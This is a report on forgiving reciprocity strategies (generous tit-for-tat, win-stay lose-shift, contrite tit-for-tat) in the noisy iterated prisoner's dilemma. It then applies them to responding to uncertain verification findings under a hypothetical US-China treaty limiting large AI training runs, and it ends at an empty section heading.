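# Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift in noisy cooperation among AI actors

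## Why errors break tit-for-tat, and how much forgiveness repairs it

Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift are rules for cooperating with a partner who might cheat, when either side sometimes makes a mistake. They come from the theory of direct reciprocity, a part of game theory and evolutionary biology that studies how two parties who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by responding in kind to each other's behaviour. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund brought generous tit-for-tat to prominence in 1992 and win-stay lose-shift in 1993. They started from a weakness in tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal rule, which works well without errors but badly once someone makes one.

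### The game and its errors

The standard model is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the payoff T and the cooperator gets S. Two cooperators get R each, and two defectors get P each. The game requires T > R > P > S, so that defection earns a higher payoff in any single round whatever the other player does. It also requires 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

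Players have no reason to cooperate if they play the game only once. Repetition gives them a reason, because defecting now can lead the other player to defect later. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated game and played them all against one another. Tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won the first tournament against 14 entries and the second in a field of 63. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. TFT won 63% of the reruns, so the original result was not a fluke. But the field favored TFT, because many entrants knew the results of the first tournament and had written programs that would cooperate well with it.

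Axelrod's players made no errors. Noise is random error in what a player does or in what it sees the other do. In an implementation error, a player means to cooperate but defects, or the reverse, and both players can see the actual move. In a perception error, such as a false alarm in treaty inspection, a player misreads the other's move and the other does not know it. Both kinds hurt TFT in much the same way because it responds only to the other side's last move. The difference matters more for rules that also depend on the player's own past moves, such as win-stay lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat.

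When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the old tournament a 1% chance of flipping, the average cooperation rate fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and TFT lost first place. One program that finished above it, written by Otto Borufsen, plays much like TFT but has extra routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation.

### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Let A and B both play TFT, and let A defect by accident in round 2.

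| Round | A plays | B plays | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | D (error) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0 | 5 |

A goes back to cooperating in round 3, since B cooperated in round 2. But B defects in round 3 to punish the accident, and A defects in round 4 in response. The two keep taking turns defecting for as long as no other error occurs, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A misreading has the same effect. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B retaliates a round later, and A, who had cooperated, then defects in response.

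A second error eventually ends the alternation. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both return to mutual cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect and earn 1 point each until a third error restarts the alternation. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, notes that the second error can as easily lead to mutual defection as to cooperation. In the long run, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player cooperates half the time and earns an average of 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25 points a round.

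That sum does not depend on the error rate, so making errors rarer delays the decline but does not raise the long-run payoff. With a 1% chance of implementation error per move, a TFT player facing another TFT player still cooperates with probability 0.68 in round 50, and with probability 0.57 in round 100. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fall to 0.57 takes about 1,000 rounds. When errors are rare, plain TFT can therefore be adequate for a short relationship but not for a long one.

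Years before Nowak and Sigmund, Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that even arbitrarily low levels of noise sharply reduce TFT's performance, leaving two TFT players with the same payoff as two players tossing coins. Glynatsi (2017) confirmed this in *Another side of Tit For Tat* by simulating 500-round matches at many noise levels. Similarly, in a population model from *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), any error removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation among deterministic rules that respond only to the other player's last move.

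### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) is TFT except that after a defection the player still cooperates with a fixed probability g, the forgiveness probability. With g = 1/3, an accidental defection sets off two retaliations on average before one player forgives. Each accident therefore produces about three defections, including the first, and a 1% rate of implementation error reduces the pair's cooperation by about 3%. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives exact long-run formulas for strategies of this type, which yield 97% cooperation and a payoff of 2.97. If the 1% error is in perception, the figures are slightly better, 98% and 2.98, because a GTFT player who wrongly sees a defection will sometimes forgive it.

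The forgiveness has to be random because, as Sigmund points out, an opponent could exploit a regular pattern. This had already happened in Axelrod's second tournament. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. In the second it came 24th, according to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, because some entrants defected every other round and never triggered the punishment. Against tit-for-two-tats, they alternated between 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating.

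Too much random forgiveness also invites exploitation, so g has a ceiling. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives it in the form that Nowak and Sigmund used:

g = min[1 − (T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P)]

Each term rules out one way of exploiting GTFT. Suppose a player defects once against GTFT and then returns to cooperating. The defection earns the player T instead of R, a gain of 2. In the next round GTFT retaliates with probability 1 − g, and if it does, the player gets S instead of R, a loss of 3. Defecting once therefore brings no net gain on average as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3, which is the term 1 − (T−R)/(R−S).

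The term (R−P)/(T−P) is the highest g at which permanent defection earns no more than cooperation. A player who defects permanently gets T in each round in which the GTFT player forgives and P in the others, for an average of (1 − g)P + gT, or 1 + 4g, per round. That must not exceed the 3 points per round from cooperation, so g can be at most 1/2.

The smaller of the two limits applies, and at these payoffs it is 1/3. Which limit is smaller depends on the payoffs. If mutual defection paid 2.5 instead of 1, permanent defection would be the greater temptation and the maximum g would fall to 1/5. Anyone setting g therefore needs at least a rough idea of all four payoffs, including how bad mutual defection is for the other side.

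The table below gives results for different values of g, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 1% implementation error rate between the two reciprocators. The defector in the last two columns never cooperates, even by accident.

| g | Cooperation between two such players | Payoff to each | Payoff against a permanent defector | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 50% | 2.25 | about 1 | about 1 |
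| 0.1 | 92% | 2.91 | about 0.9 | about 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 2.95 | about 0.8 | about 1.8 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 2.97 | about 2/3 | about 7/3 |
| 1/2 | 98% | 2.98 | about 1/2 | about 3 |

At g = 1/3, the permanent defector scores 7/3 and the GTFT player scores 2/3. The defector would still have done better by cooperating, which could have scored close to 3. Molander's claim that generosity need not expose a player to exploitation therefore holds only in the sense that the other side gains nothing by defecting. A GTFT player who meets a committed defector still loses more than a TFT player would.

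Raising forgiveness from g = 0 to g = 0.1 recovers almost nine tenths of the payoff that two TFT players lose to errors, and raising it further to 1/3 adds only 0.06 a round. When errors are rare, there is a good case for keeping g below 1/3, especially since a single defection breaks even at exactly 1/3, which leaves no margin. (With 1% error, the break-even point is slightly lower, about 0.325, because errors weaken the link between a defection and its punishment.) Frequent errors strengthen the case for more forgiveness. At an implementation error rate of 10%, two players with g = 0.1 cooperate only 64% of the time, compared with 79% for two players with g = 1/3.

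These figures describe a reciprocator playing a copy of itself or a pure defector. Results in mixed populations are harder to predict. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous TFT was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, but that contrite tit-for-tat did better against players who had. In the noisy rerun by Knight and colleagues, the winner cooperated at a rate of 0.61, slightly below the average entrant, while TFT cooperated at 0.70. This is some evidence against generosity when many players are exploitable or unresponsive, although Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test disadvantages programs whose authors had no reason to plan for errors.

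### The 1992 simulation

GTFT may work well for a pair that has settled on it, yet a population of self-interested players might never reach it. Nowak and Sigmund studied this problem in "Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations" (*Nature*, 1992). They described each strategy by p, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Written as (p, q), TFT is (1, 0), permanent defection is (0, 0) and GTFT is (1, 1/3). They drew 99 strategies at random, added one near TFT at (0.99, 0.01), and, as Brembs recounts, gave each 1% of the population. Every strategy played every other in an endlessly repeated game with errors, and those with higher payoffs took a larger share of the next generation.

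Most runs ended in defection unless the starting population included TFT or a strategy very like it. Nowak and Sigmund nearly missed this. Discover reports that their first runs, on Nowak's laptop over Christmas, strongly favored cooperation because a home-made random number generator was producing TFT too often. After they fixed the generator, defectors kept winning, and the pair took two weeks to notice that including 1% TFT at the start reversed the result.

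For about the first hundred generations, a run with TFT looks like a run without it. Strategies close to permanent defection spread by exploiting indiscriminate cooperators, and the TFT-like players shrink to a small minority. Once few cooperators are left to exploit, the defectors mostly meet each other and earn about 1 point a round. The TFT-like players lose almost nothing against defectors and earn 2.25 points a round with each other, even with their cycles of retaliation, so their numbers recover and the defectors die out.

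At that point the feuds begin to matter, because near-TFT players earn 2.25 from one another, while a newcomer with g = 1/3 earns about 2.92 in the same population. After about 300 generations, the strategy closest to GTFT has taken over. Nowak and Sigmund therefore concluded that TFT is "the pivot, rather than the aim, of an evolution towards cooperation" (quoted in Grim (1996), *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma*).

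GTFT could not have started the shift from defection to cooperation, because defectors gain at its expense each time it forgives them. With 1% error, near-TFT players start to outscore defectors before reaching 1% of the population, whereas players with g = 1/3 must reach about 35%.

Grim repeated the experiment with 121 evenly spaced strategies and got the same sequence, but more slowly. Near-TFT had eliminated the defectors by generation 250, and then strategies with forgiveness rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 replaced one another in turn. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves later proved that generosity can take over in a reduced model with only defectors, near-TFT players and one generous strategy, but only from some starting mixes and up to a maximum level of forgiveness.

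Two of Grim's other findings are reasons not to treat a forgiveness rate of 1/3 as universally optimal. The winning strategy, which had a forgiveness rate of 0.3, shrank to less than a trillionth of its original share before it recovered. The mathematics allows this, but no real population would survive it. When Grim placed the players on a grid where each met only its neighbours, the most successful strategy forgave about two in three defections, twice the supposed optimum.

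The 1992 run also settled because no new strategies could enter it. With a steady supply of mutants, the population never settles. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, writes that cooperation is never fully stable, and that a defecting population still has to wait for TFT-like strategies to invade. Established cooperation typically fails because the reciprocators become too lenient through drift, which lets defectors back in. In populations of a thousand, with mutation rates of around 1%, strategies are varied enough to slow that drift, and cooperation lasts nearly all the time. Populations of a hundred lose it much more readily.

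## How win-stay lose-shift works, and when to choose it

Two GTFT players end a feud when one of them happens to forgive. Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS), which many papers call Pavlov, ends the feud in a fixed number of rounds. A WSLS player repeats its last move if the move earned a high payoff (T or R) and changes it if the payoff was low (P or S).

| Own last move | Other's last move | Payoff | Next move |
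|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | R = 3 | C |
| C | D | S = 0 | D |
| D | C | T = 5 | D |
| D | D | P = 1 | C |

A win-stay lose-shift player cooperates if both sides made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. It therefore has to remember its own last move as well as the other side's, while a TFT or GTFT player only has to remember the other side's.

### Recovery from errors

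A and B both play WSLS in the two cases below. In the first, A defects by accident in round 2. In the second, A cooperates in round 2 but misreads B's cooperation as defection.

| Round | Accident: A, B | Payoffs | Misreading: A, B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | D (error), C | 5, 0 | C, C (A sees D) | 3, 3 |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | C, C | 3, 3 | D, D | 1, 1 |
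| 5 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |

After the accident, A has earned 5 and so defects again, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, and both switch back to cooperation. Recovering from the misreading takes one round longer because A does not act on it until round 3. A must rely on the move it thinks it saw, since it would notice the mistake if it learned its true payoff at once. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) points out that the pair also recovers if a player misperceives its own move.

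Either kind of error lowers the pair's total over two rounds by 5 points, from 12 to 7. With a 1% implementation error rate, each player averages about 2.95 points per round. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) derives the general formula R + e(T + 2P + S − 4R) for a small error rate e.

That is what two GTFT players earn with g = 0.2, and slightly less than the 2.97 they earn with g = 1/3. An error leads to three defections on average under both WSLS and GTFT with g = 1/3, but under WSLS two of them fall in the same round, and mutual defection is the worst outcome for the pair. The gap widens as errors become more common. At an error rate of 10%, two WSLS players earn 2.60 each and two GTFT players with g = 1/3 earn 2.74. WSLS is also a poor fit for any relationship in which a single round of mutual defection does lasting damage, because every error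 leads to one.

### The 1993 simulations

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation included only strategies that respond to the other player's last move, and no new strategies could enter. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) lifted both restrictions. Each strategy now consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the outcomes R, S, T and P, and mutation kept introducing new strategies. In this notation, WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1) and GTFT is (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3). WSLS was unexpectedly successful in the new simulation.

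*Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation* (Sigmund, 1998) reports that such runs tend to alternate between long periods of little change and sudden shifts, with outcomes that depend heavily on what happened earlier. Given enough time, most runs reach a cooperative phase that is long-lasting but not permanent. This phase rests on WSLS if 2R is greater than T + P. WSLS players cannot displace defectors by themselves, so TFT has to spread first, as it did before GTFT in 1992.

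Nowak and Sigmund attribute the success of WSLS to two advantages over TFT: it corrects occasional mistakes, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. A WSLS player who accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator earns 5, and so keeps defecting until another error occurs. Over the long run, the WSLS player defects half the time and averages 4, while the cooperator averages 1.5. Since WSLS players average 2.95 against each other, unconditional cooperators cannot spread among them.

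Among GTFT players with g = 1/3, by contrast, an unconditional cooperator earns about 2.97, the same as everyone else, so such cooperators can spread by chance and let defectors back in. Win-stay lose-shift's ability to exploit unconditional cooperators therefore matters for a population's stability over many generations. It is of little help in choosing a rule for one long relationship, and it is a drawback if the other side is a trusting partner nobody wants to exploit.

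### Persistent defectors

Against a permanent defector, a WSLS player cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, and then switches back to cooperation because 1 is also a low payoff. It averages 0.5 a round, compared with about 1 for TFT and 2/3 for GTFT with g = 1/3. The defector averages 3 against WSLS.

A player who defects once against WSLS and then follows the rule gets T and then P, whereas cooperating both times would have earned R twice. A permanent defector alternates between T and P. WSLS therefore deters both kinds of defection only if 2R is greater than T + P. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both sides equal 6, so the condition just fails. Errors then make permanent defection more profitable, because WSLS players average only 2.95 per round with each other, while a permanent defector among them averages 3.

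The condition is stricter if the relationship might end. If the probability of another round is w, Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition as R + wR > T + wP, so w must exceed (T − R)/(R − P). At the usual payoffs, w would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If mutual cooperation paid 3.5 instead of 3, w would only have to exceed 0.6, the value at which a relationship lasts 2.5 rounds on average. A small change in the value of cooperation can therefore decide whether WSLS is safe to use.

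In borderline cases, it helps to add a little randomness, for example by cooperating after mutual defection with probability 0.9 instead of always. A permanent defector then earns about 2.90, while two players using the modified rule still earn about 2.94 each with 1% error. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) found that variants of this kind can resist both permanent defectors and unconditional cooperators. In an evolving population they do not last, because players who are more willing to return to cooperation recover faster from errors and replace them, which allows defectors to return. This matters less to someone who can fix the rule in advance.

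### Contrite tit-for-tat

Contrite tit-for-tat handles accidents while staying as firm as TFT against defectors. Each player has a good or bad standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player using this strategy cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is not.

If A defects by accident, A loses its good standing. In the next round B defects in punishment without losing its own standing, and A cooperates. Both are then in good standing and resume cooperation. The pair loses only 2 points to the accident, so with 1% implementation error each player earns about 2.98. A permanent defector gains nothing after the first round. Boerlijst and colleagues recount a proof by the economist Robert Sugden that, when implementation errors are rare, any player who departs from the rule against a contrite opponent does worse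 than one who follows it. This result holds for all prisoner's dilemma payoffs, unlike the condition for WSLS.

Contrition fails after perception errors because it works only if both sides agree about who did what. If A wrongly believes that B defected, A defects in the next round and considers the defection justified. B saw no provocation, so B punishes A. A considers that punishment unprovoked and retaliates. They then alternate as two TFT players would, averaging 2.5 a round. Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a variant called Prudent Pavlov, which has different rules for standing and copes with both kinds of error.

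Contrite TFT did well in their simulations, where misreading was impossible. They ran 100 simulations at each of two values of T, starting from a population of permanent defectors, with mutation and a 0.1% implementation error rate. With T = 3.5, contrite TFT or a similar rule took over in 71 runs, and WSLS or a similar rule in 20. The other nine ended in a rule under which players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With T = 5.5, where WSLS fails its stability condition, contrite rules took over in 79 runs and WSLS in none.

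Wu and Axelrod preferred contrition against players who have adapted to noise, but that preference also rests on errors in carrying out a choice. They judged WSLS not to be robust, which is unsurprising because it loses to defectors. Neither result supports using contrite TFT where the main danger is a false alarm.

### Which rule wins in a population

Several later studies use a simpler game in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. The stability condition for WSLS is then b/c > 2. Imhof and colleagues let unconditional cooperators, permanent defectors, TFT players and WSLS players compete in a large population with errors and rare mutations. WSLS players took over if b/c was above 2, and permanent defectors took over if it was below 2. Without TFT players, the threshold rose to 3 or more.

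Adding GTFT changed the outcome mainly when cooperation was only moderately valuable. In a population of 10,000 with b/c = 1.5, GTFT with g = 0.1 had a long-run share of 63%, against 36% for permanent defection. With g = 1/3, the highest safe forgiveness probability in that game, GTFT's share was 4% and permanent defection's was 95%. At b/c = 2.5, WSLS had at least 93% at every value of g tested. These results are further evidence for setting g well below the highest safe value, and for preferring WSLS only when cooperation is worth clearly more than twice its cost.

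Baek and colleagues compared rules that respond only to the other player's last move with rules that can also respond to the player's own. They used populations of 100, a 1% error rate and a benefit of cooperation, b, of 1. Among the first kind, selection favored a GTFT-like rule as long as the cost of cooperation was below about 0.25. Among the second kind, a version of WSLS did best up to a cost of about 0.45, though its lead was sometimes modest. Among the 16 rules of the second kind without randomness, WSLS had a 26% share at a cost of 0.2, compared with 11% for permanent defection. At a cost of 0.6, WSLS had 8% and permanent defection had 27%. When selection was stronger and the cost was low, the WSLS share came close to 100%.

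Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, make a case for generosity instead. They studied rules that fix a relationship between the two players' payoffs. Under a generous rule, if the other player earns less than it would from mutual cooperation, the player using the rule loses even more. The two extremes are TFT, under which both players lose the same amount, and GTFT at its maximum g, under which the other player loses nothing.

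Stewart and Plotkin then looked for rules that selection would not help any mutant replace. In a large population, the generous rules that qualify are those under which the other player loses at least half as much as the player using the rule. Neither GTFT at its maximum g nor WSLS qualifies. In their example, with b = 3 and c = 1, the maximum g is 2/3, but a GTFT-type rule qualifies only if g is at most about 0.29.

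This result is a weaker objection to WSLS than it may seem. The test assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on which players others imitate, and it has no error term, so it doesn't measure the benefit of correcting mistakes. In simulations that allowed any rule based on the last round, strategies near WSLS still did well, and Stewart and Plotkin report that the winner depends on population size, mutation rate and the available strategies. Defectors tended to win in very small populations.

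### How people play

*Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wedekind and Milinski, 1996) tested whether people use either rule. According to a textbook account, Frozen Evolution's *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*, 58 first-year biology students in Bern played for money, both moving simultaneously and taking turns. The two rules can be told apart after a player defects against a cooperator, when a GTFT player cooperates and a WSLS player defects again. About twice as many students behaved like WSLS players as like GTFT players. They used the same approach in both versions of the game, although theory recommends WSLS only for the simultaneous one. Their strategies also drew on several past rounds and earned more than either simple rule.

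In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Milinski and Wedekind, 1998), participants played the game while also searching for matching pairs among 32 cards. The extra memory load impaired their strategic play. Baek and colleagues take the two experiments as evidence of a trade-off between playing a sophisticated strategy and doing well at a second task. This trade-off would favor simple rules for busy people, but software can easily remember one extra move.

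The evidence that people use WSLS is weaker than the Bern result suggests. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, point out that Wedekind and Milinski's subjects rarely cooperated after mutual defection, although WSLS requires it. They think the data fit a rule of lasting retaliation better.

Their own experiment was larger, with 384 subjects at Harvard, and included errors by design. The computer reversed each move with a probability of 1/8 (1/16 or zero in control sessions), and subjects saw the other player's actual move but not the intended one. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. The ratio b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4.

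Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies best explained the choices. At the 1/8 error rate, they found no evidence of WSLS at any payoff level, even at b/c = 4, where WSLS is an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by abandoning it if everyone else used it. Against the strategies people were using, WSLS would have earned about 25.4 points a game, compared with 29.0 for TFT, 29.7 for tit-for-two-tats and 21.0 for permanent defection.

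Most subjects tolerated a first defection. At b/c = 4, they went on cooperating after it 66% of the time when the error rate was 1/8, compared with 42% when there were no errors. A preliminary analysis suggested that most of this tolerance came from rules with longer memory, such as waiting for a second defection, rather than from random forgiveness as in GTFT. Such rules can in principle be exploited. A player who defected first and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than anyone, but nobody seems to have discovered this. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies which rules based on the other player's last several moves can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium.

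### Choosing between the rules

The first thing to check is whether the two sides act simultaneously, because WSLS does not correct errors when players take turns. Many exchanges involve taking turns, and *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* gives the examples of people asking for favors and vampire bats sharing blood. If A defects by accident after B has cooperated, the two moves differ, so B defects. A then sees two defections and cooperates. B has just defected and A has cooperated, so B defects again. The sequence continues with two defections for every cooperation until another error occurs.

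Sigmund reports that Firm But Fair, which defects only after an unwarranted defection by the other player, won in simulations with alternating moves. Under that rule, B retaliates once and then both cooperate. GTFT also works with alternating moves, since it depends only on the other player's last move.

The choice also depends on whether the other side will use the same rule. Against a TFT player, a WSLS player earns only 2.25 a round in the long run, no better than when two TFT players meet, and against a contrite player it earns about 2.33. Against GTFT with g = 1/3 and a 1% error rate, the WSLS player earns about 2.93 and the GTFT player about 2.77. WSLS therefore makes most sense when the two sides can agree on it, while GTFT is a better choice when the other side's rule is unknown.

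| Conditions | Rule |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves, misreadings possible, both sides adopt the same rule, and 2R well above T + P | WSLS |
| Other side's rule unknown, or 2R close to or below T + P | GTFT, with g below its ceiling |
| Accidental defections that both sides can see, with little risk of misreading | Contrite TFT |
| Alternating moves | GTFT or Firm But Fair |
| Many persistent defectors and a short relationship | TFT |

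## Responding to uncertain findings under an AI arms control agreement

In an arms control agreement, restraint is cooperation and a violation is defection. Each government has to infer the other's move from the findings of inspectors, sensors and intelligence services, which can raise false alarms or miss real violations. A government that wants to use GTFT or WSLS has to define a violation, estimate how often its verification makes each kind of error, choose a response, and check that the other side would not gain by cheating against that response. There may be no published model of an AI treaty that uses either rule, so a government would have to adapt them from the general theory.

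### What inspectors can see

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers one possible agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any AI training run above a set threshold of computation, and an undeclared run of that size would be a violation. Large runs are a reasonable target because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Negotiators would still have to decide how small a hidden run the verification system must catch, how quickly it must do so, and how to count a run split among several firms or countries. The threshold would also become outdated as better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation.

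Satellites and spies can reveal roughly how much a state is investing in chips and power, but not what it computes with them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that rules on data center computations are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and use a jointly checked facility to analyze sensitive records without exposing them. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify after those five years.

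A cheater can escape notice by hiding a cluster of chips or splitting up a training run. False alarms can arise because the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and intelligence work, so heavy use does not prove that a prohibited run took place. Mismatched records can also cause false alarms. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) reports that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, some US officials worried that the Soviet Union's declared inventory did not match CIA production records.

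### Estimating the error rates

The detection probability d is the chance that a real violation is found within one review period. The false alarm rate a is the chance that a compliant party is found in violation in the same period. A government has to estimate the two together, because it can always raise d by accusing on weaker evidence, which also raises a. As O'Neill points out, a government that accused the other side every time would never miss a violation, but the treaty would collapse.

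The parties could estimate a by running the system on facilities that both know to be compliant, and d by staging hidden training runs. Daley recommends tests with agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave, independent replication and stated margins of error. Such tests will probably overstate d, because people staging an evasion are likely to try less hard than real cheaters. Seismologists had the same problem with detecting nuclear tests, since their data came from explosions that nobody had tried to conceal.

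No one seems to have measured a and d for a complete AI verification system yet. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues expect that inspectors will find it much harder to get deep access to AI systems and training data than to get reports from developers. They also scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements, and the highest score was 59 out of 100, for the START I nuclear treaty.

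### How much forgiveness deters cheating

The following example is this report's own calculation. In each review period, the other side's restraint adds b to a government's payoff, and the government's own restraint subtracts c. A payoff one period later counts for D times as much, where D is a discount factor, not a defection. Both governments use generous tit-for-tat (GTFT). After a finding, a government suspends its restraint for one period with probability 1 − g and otherwise keeps to the agreement.

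A government that cheats for one period saves c. Cheating raises the chance of a finding from a to d, and therefore raises the chance of retaliation by (d − a)(1 − g). Retaliation costs the cheater b a period later, so the expected loss is D b (d − a)(1 − g). Cheating does not pay as long as this loss is at least c, which means:

g ≤ 1 − c/[D b (d − a)]

The same limit applies to cheating that lasts several periods, since each period is a separate gamble at the same odds. With perfect verification and no discounting, the limit is 1 − c/b, the same as the original GTFT limit for these payoffs. The table uses b/c = 3 and D = 0.95.

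| Verification | d | a | Highest safe g | Restraint under GTFT at that g | Restraint under TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 96% | 80% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 86% | 83% |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.1 | none | cheating pays | cheating pays |

At these payoffs, even unforgiving retaliation deters only if d − a is at least 0.35. A government whose verification falls short of that needs better evidence or a heavier response, and changing g will not help.

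Strong verification does slightly worse than moderate verification under TFT, because a missed violation can end a feud and better detection makes such misses rarer. If detection were perfect and 5% of compliant periods still produced a false alarm, two governments using TFT would end up in permanent mutual violation, because false alarms would keep starting feuds and no missed violations would end them. Two governments using GTFT with g = 0.63, the highest safe value in that case, would show restraint 97% of the time.

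Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found a similar asymmetry when noise ran in one direction. Noise favoring cooperation helped forgiving strategies escape feuds and permanent defection, but also exposed them to exploitation. Noise favoring defection drove easily provoked strategies into feuds, although generosity and contrition could reduce the effect. Contrite TFT was generally among the best performers, but its weakness after misreadings is still a drawback here.

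Setting g well below its limit is safer. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) shows that deterrence fails abruptly once an inspector sets the accusation threshold slightly wrong. A small error in setting g has the same effect. With strong verification, g = 0.53 no longer deters cheating if the true d is 0.7 instead of 0.8. Setting g at 0.3 lowers restraint from 96% to 93% but still deters cheating if d is as low as 0.56.

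These figures apply if findings are independent and each response lasts one period. If inspectors misread the same facility in every review, a single mistake will produce a string of retaliations. A longer response would deter more but would also make each false alarm more harmful.

### Responding when most alarms are false

When deterrence works, violations are rare, so most alarms are false. If a government with strong verification thinks there is a 2% chance that the other side cheated, an alarm should raise its estimate to only about 25%.

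O'Neill shows that better verification can make alarms less convincing. In one example, an improved detector raises the share of violations caught from 30% to 76% and cuts the false alarm rate from 20% to 10%. The other side then cheats 12% of the time instead of 53%, so the chance that an alarm reflects actual cheating falls from 63% to 50%. Ambiguous alarms are therefore poor evidence that a treaty is failing. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, describes a related paradox in which governments use verification technology less often as it improves.

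A threat to retaliate is hard to carry out when the alarm may be false. With strong verification and g = 0.3, a government that retaliates gains c now but loses about 1.5c in the next period, because the other side may retaliate in turn. Weissenberger notes that an inspector that has secured compliance is tempted to stop challenging anything, which would remove the deterrent, but assumes that the inspector can commit itself in advance. O'Neill doubts that a government could do so unless something forced it to keep its word.

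A treaty could help by authorizing a limited response to a public finding of a violation and stating that this response is not itself a violation. If both sides honored that rule, a false alarm would interrupt restraint for one period without starting a cycle of retaliation. Even under tit-for-tat, strong verification would then give about 95% restraint instead of 80%. This would be politically difficult because a compliant government would have to accept punishment for a violation it knows it did not commit.

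### Waiting for a second alarm

Another way to reduce mistakes is to respond only after two alarms in three periods. With strong verification, the chance of wrongly responding to three periods of compliance is 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single period under the simpler rule. The chance of catching a violation that lasts all three periods is 90%, compared with 80% for a single period under the simpler rule. But with moderate verification, the chance of catching a three-period violation stays at 50%, and with weak verification it falls from 40% to 35%.

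The response also has to last longer than one period. With strong verification, cheating for three periods saves about 2.9c, while the cheater loses only about 2.3c on average from a one-period response. A three-period response deters sustained cheating but not one violation every three periods, which has only an 8% chance of producing two alarms. Entrants in Axelrod's second tournament exploited tit-for-two-tats in much the same way. The rule is therefore suited to deterring violations that are useful only if they continue for several periods, such as a long training run.

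Waiting is risky if there is little time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding computing power, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts one year in, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in.

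With quarterly reviews, the second alarm will come at least six months after the cheating begins. That leaves time to respond at the start of the pause, but not two years into it. Monthly reviews would allow a response after two or three months, but inspectors would gather less evidence in each period, so d would probably be lower.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

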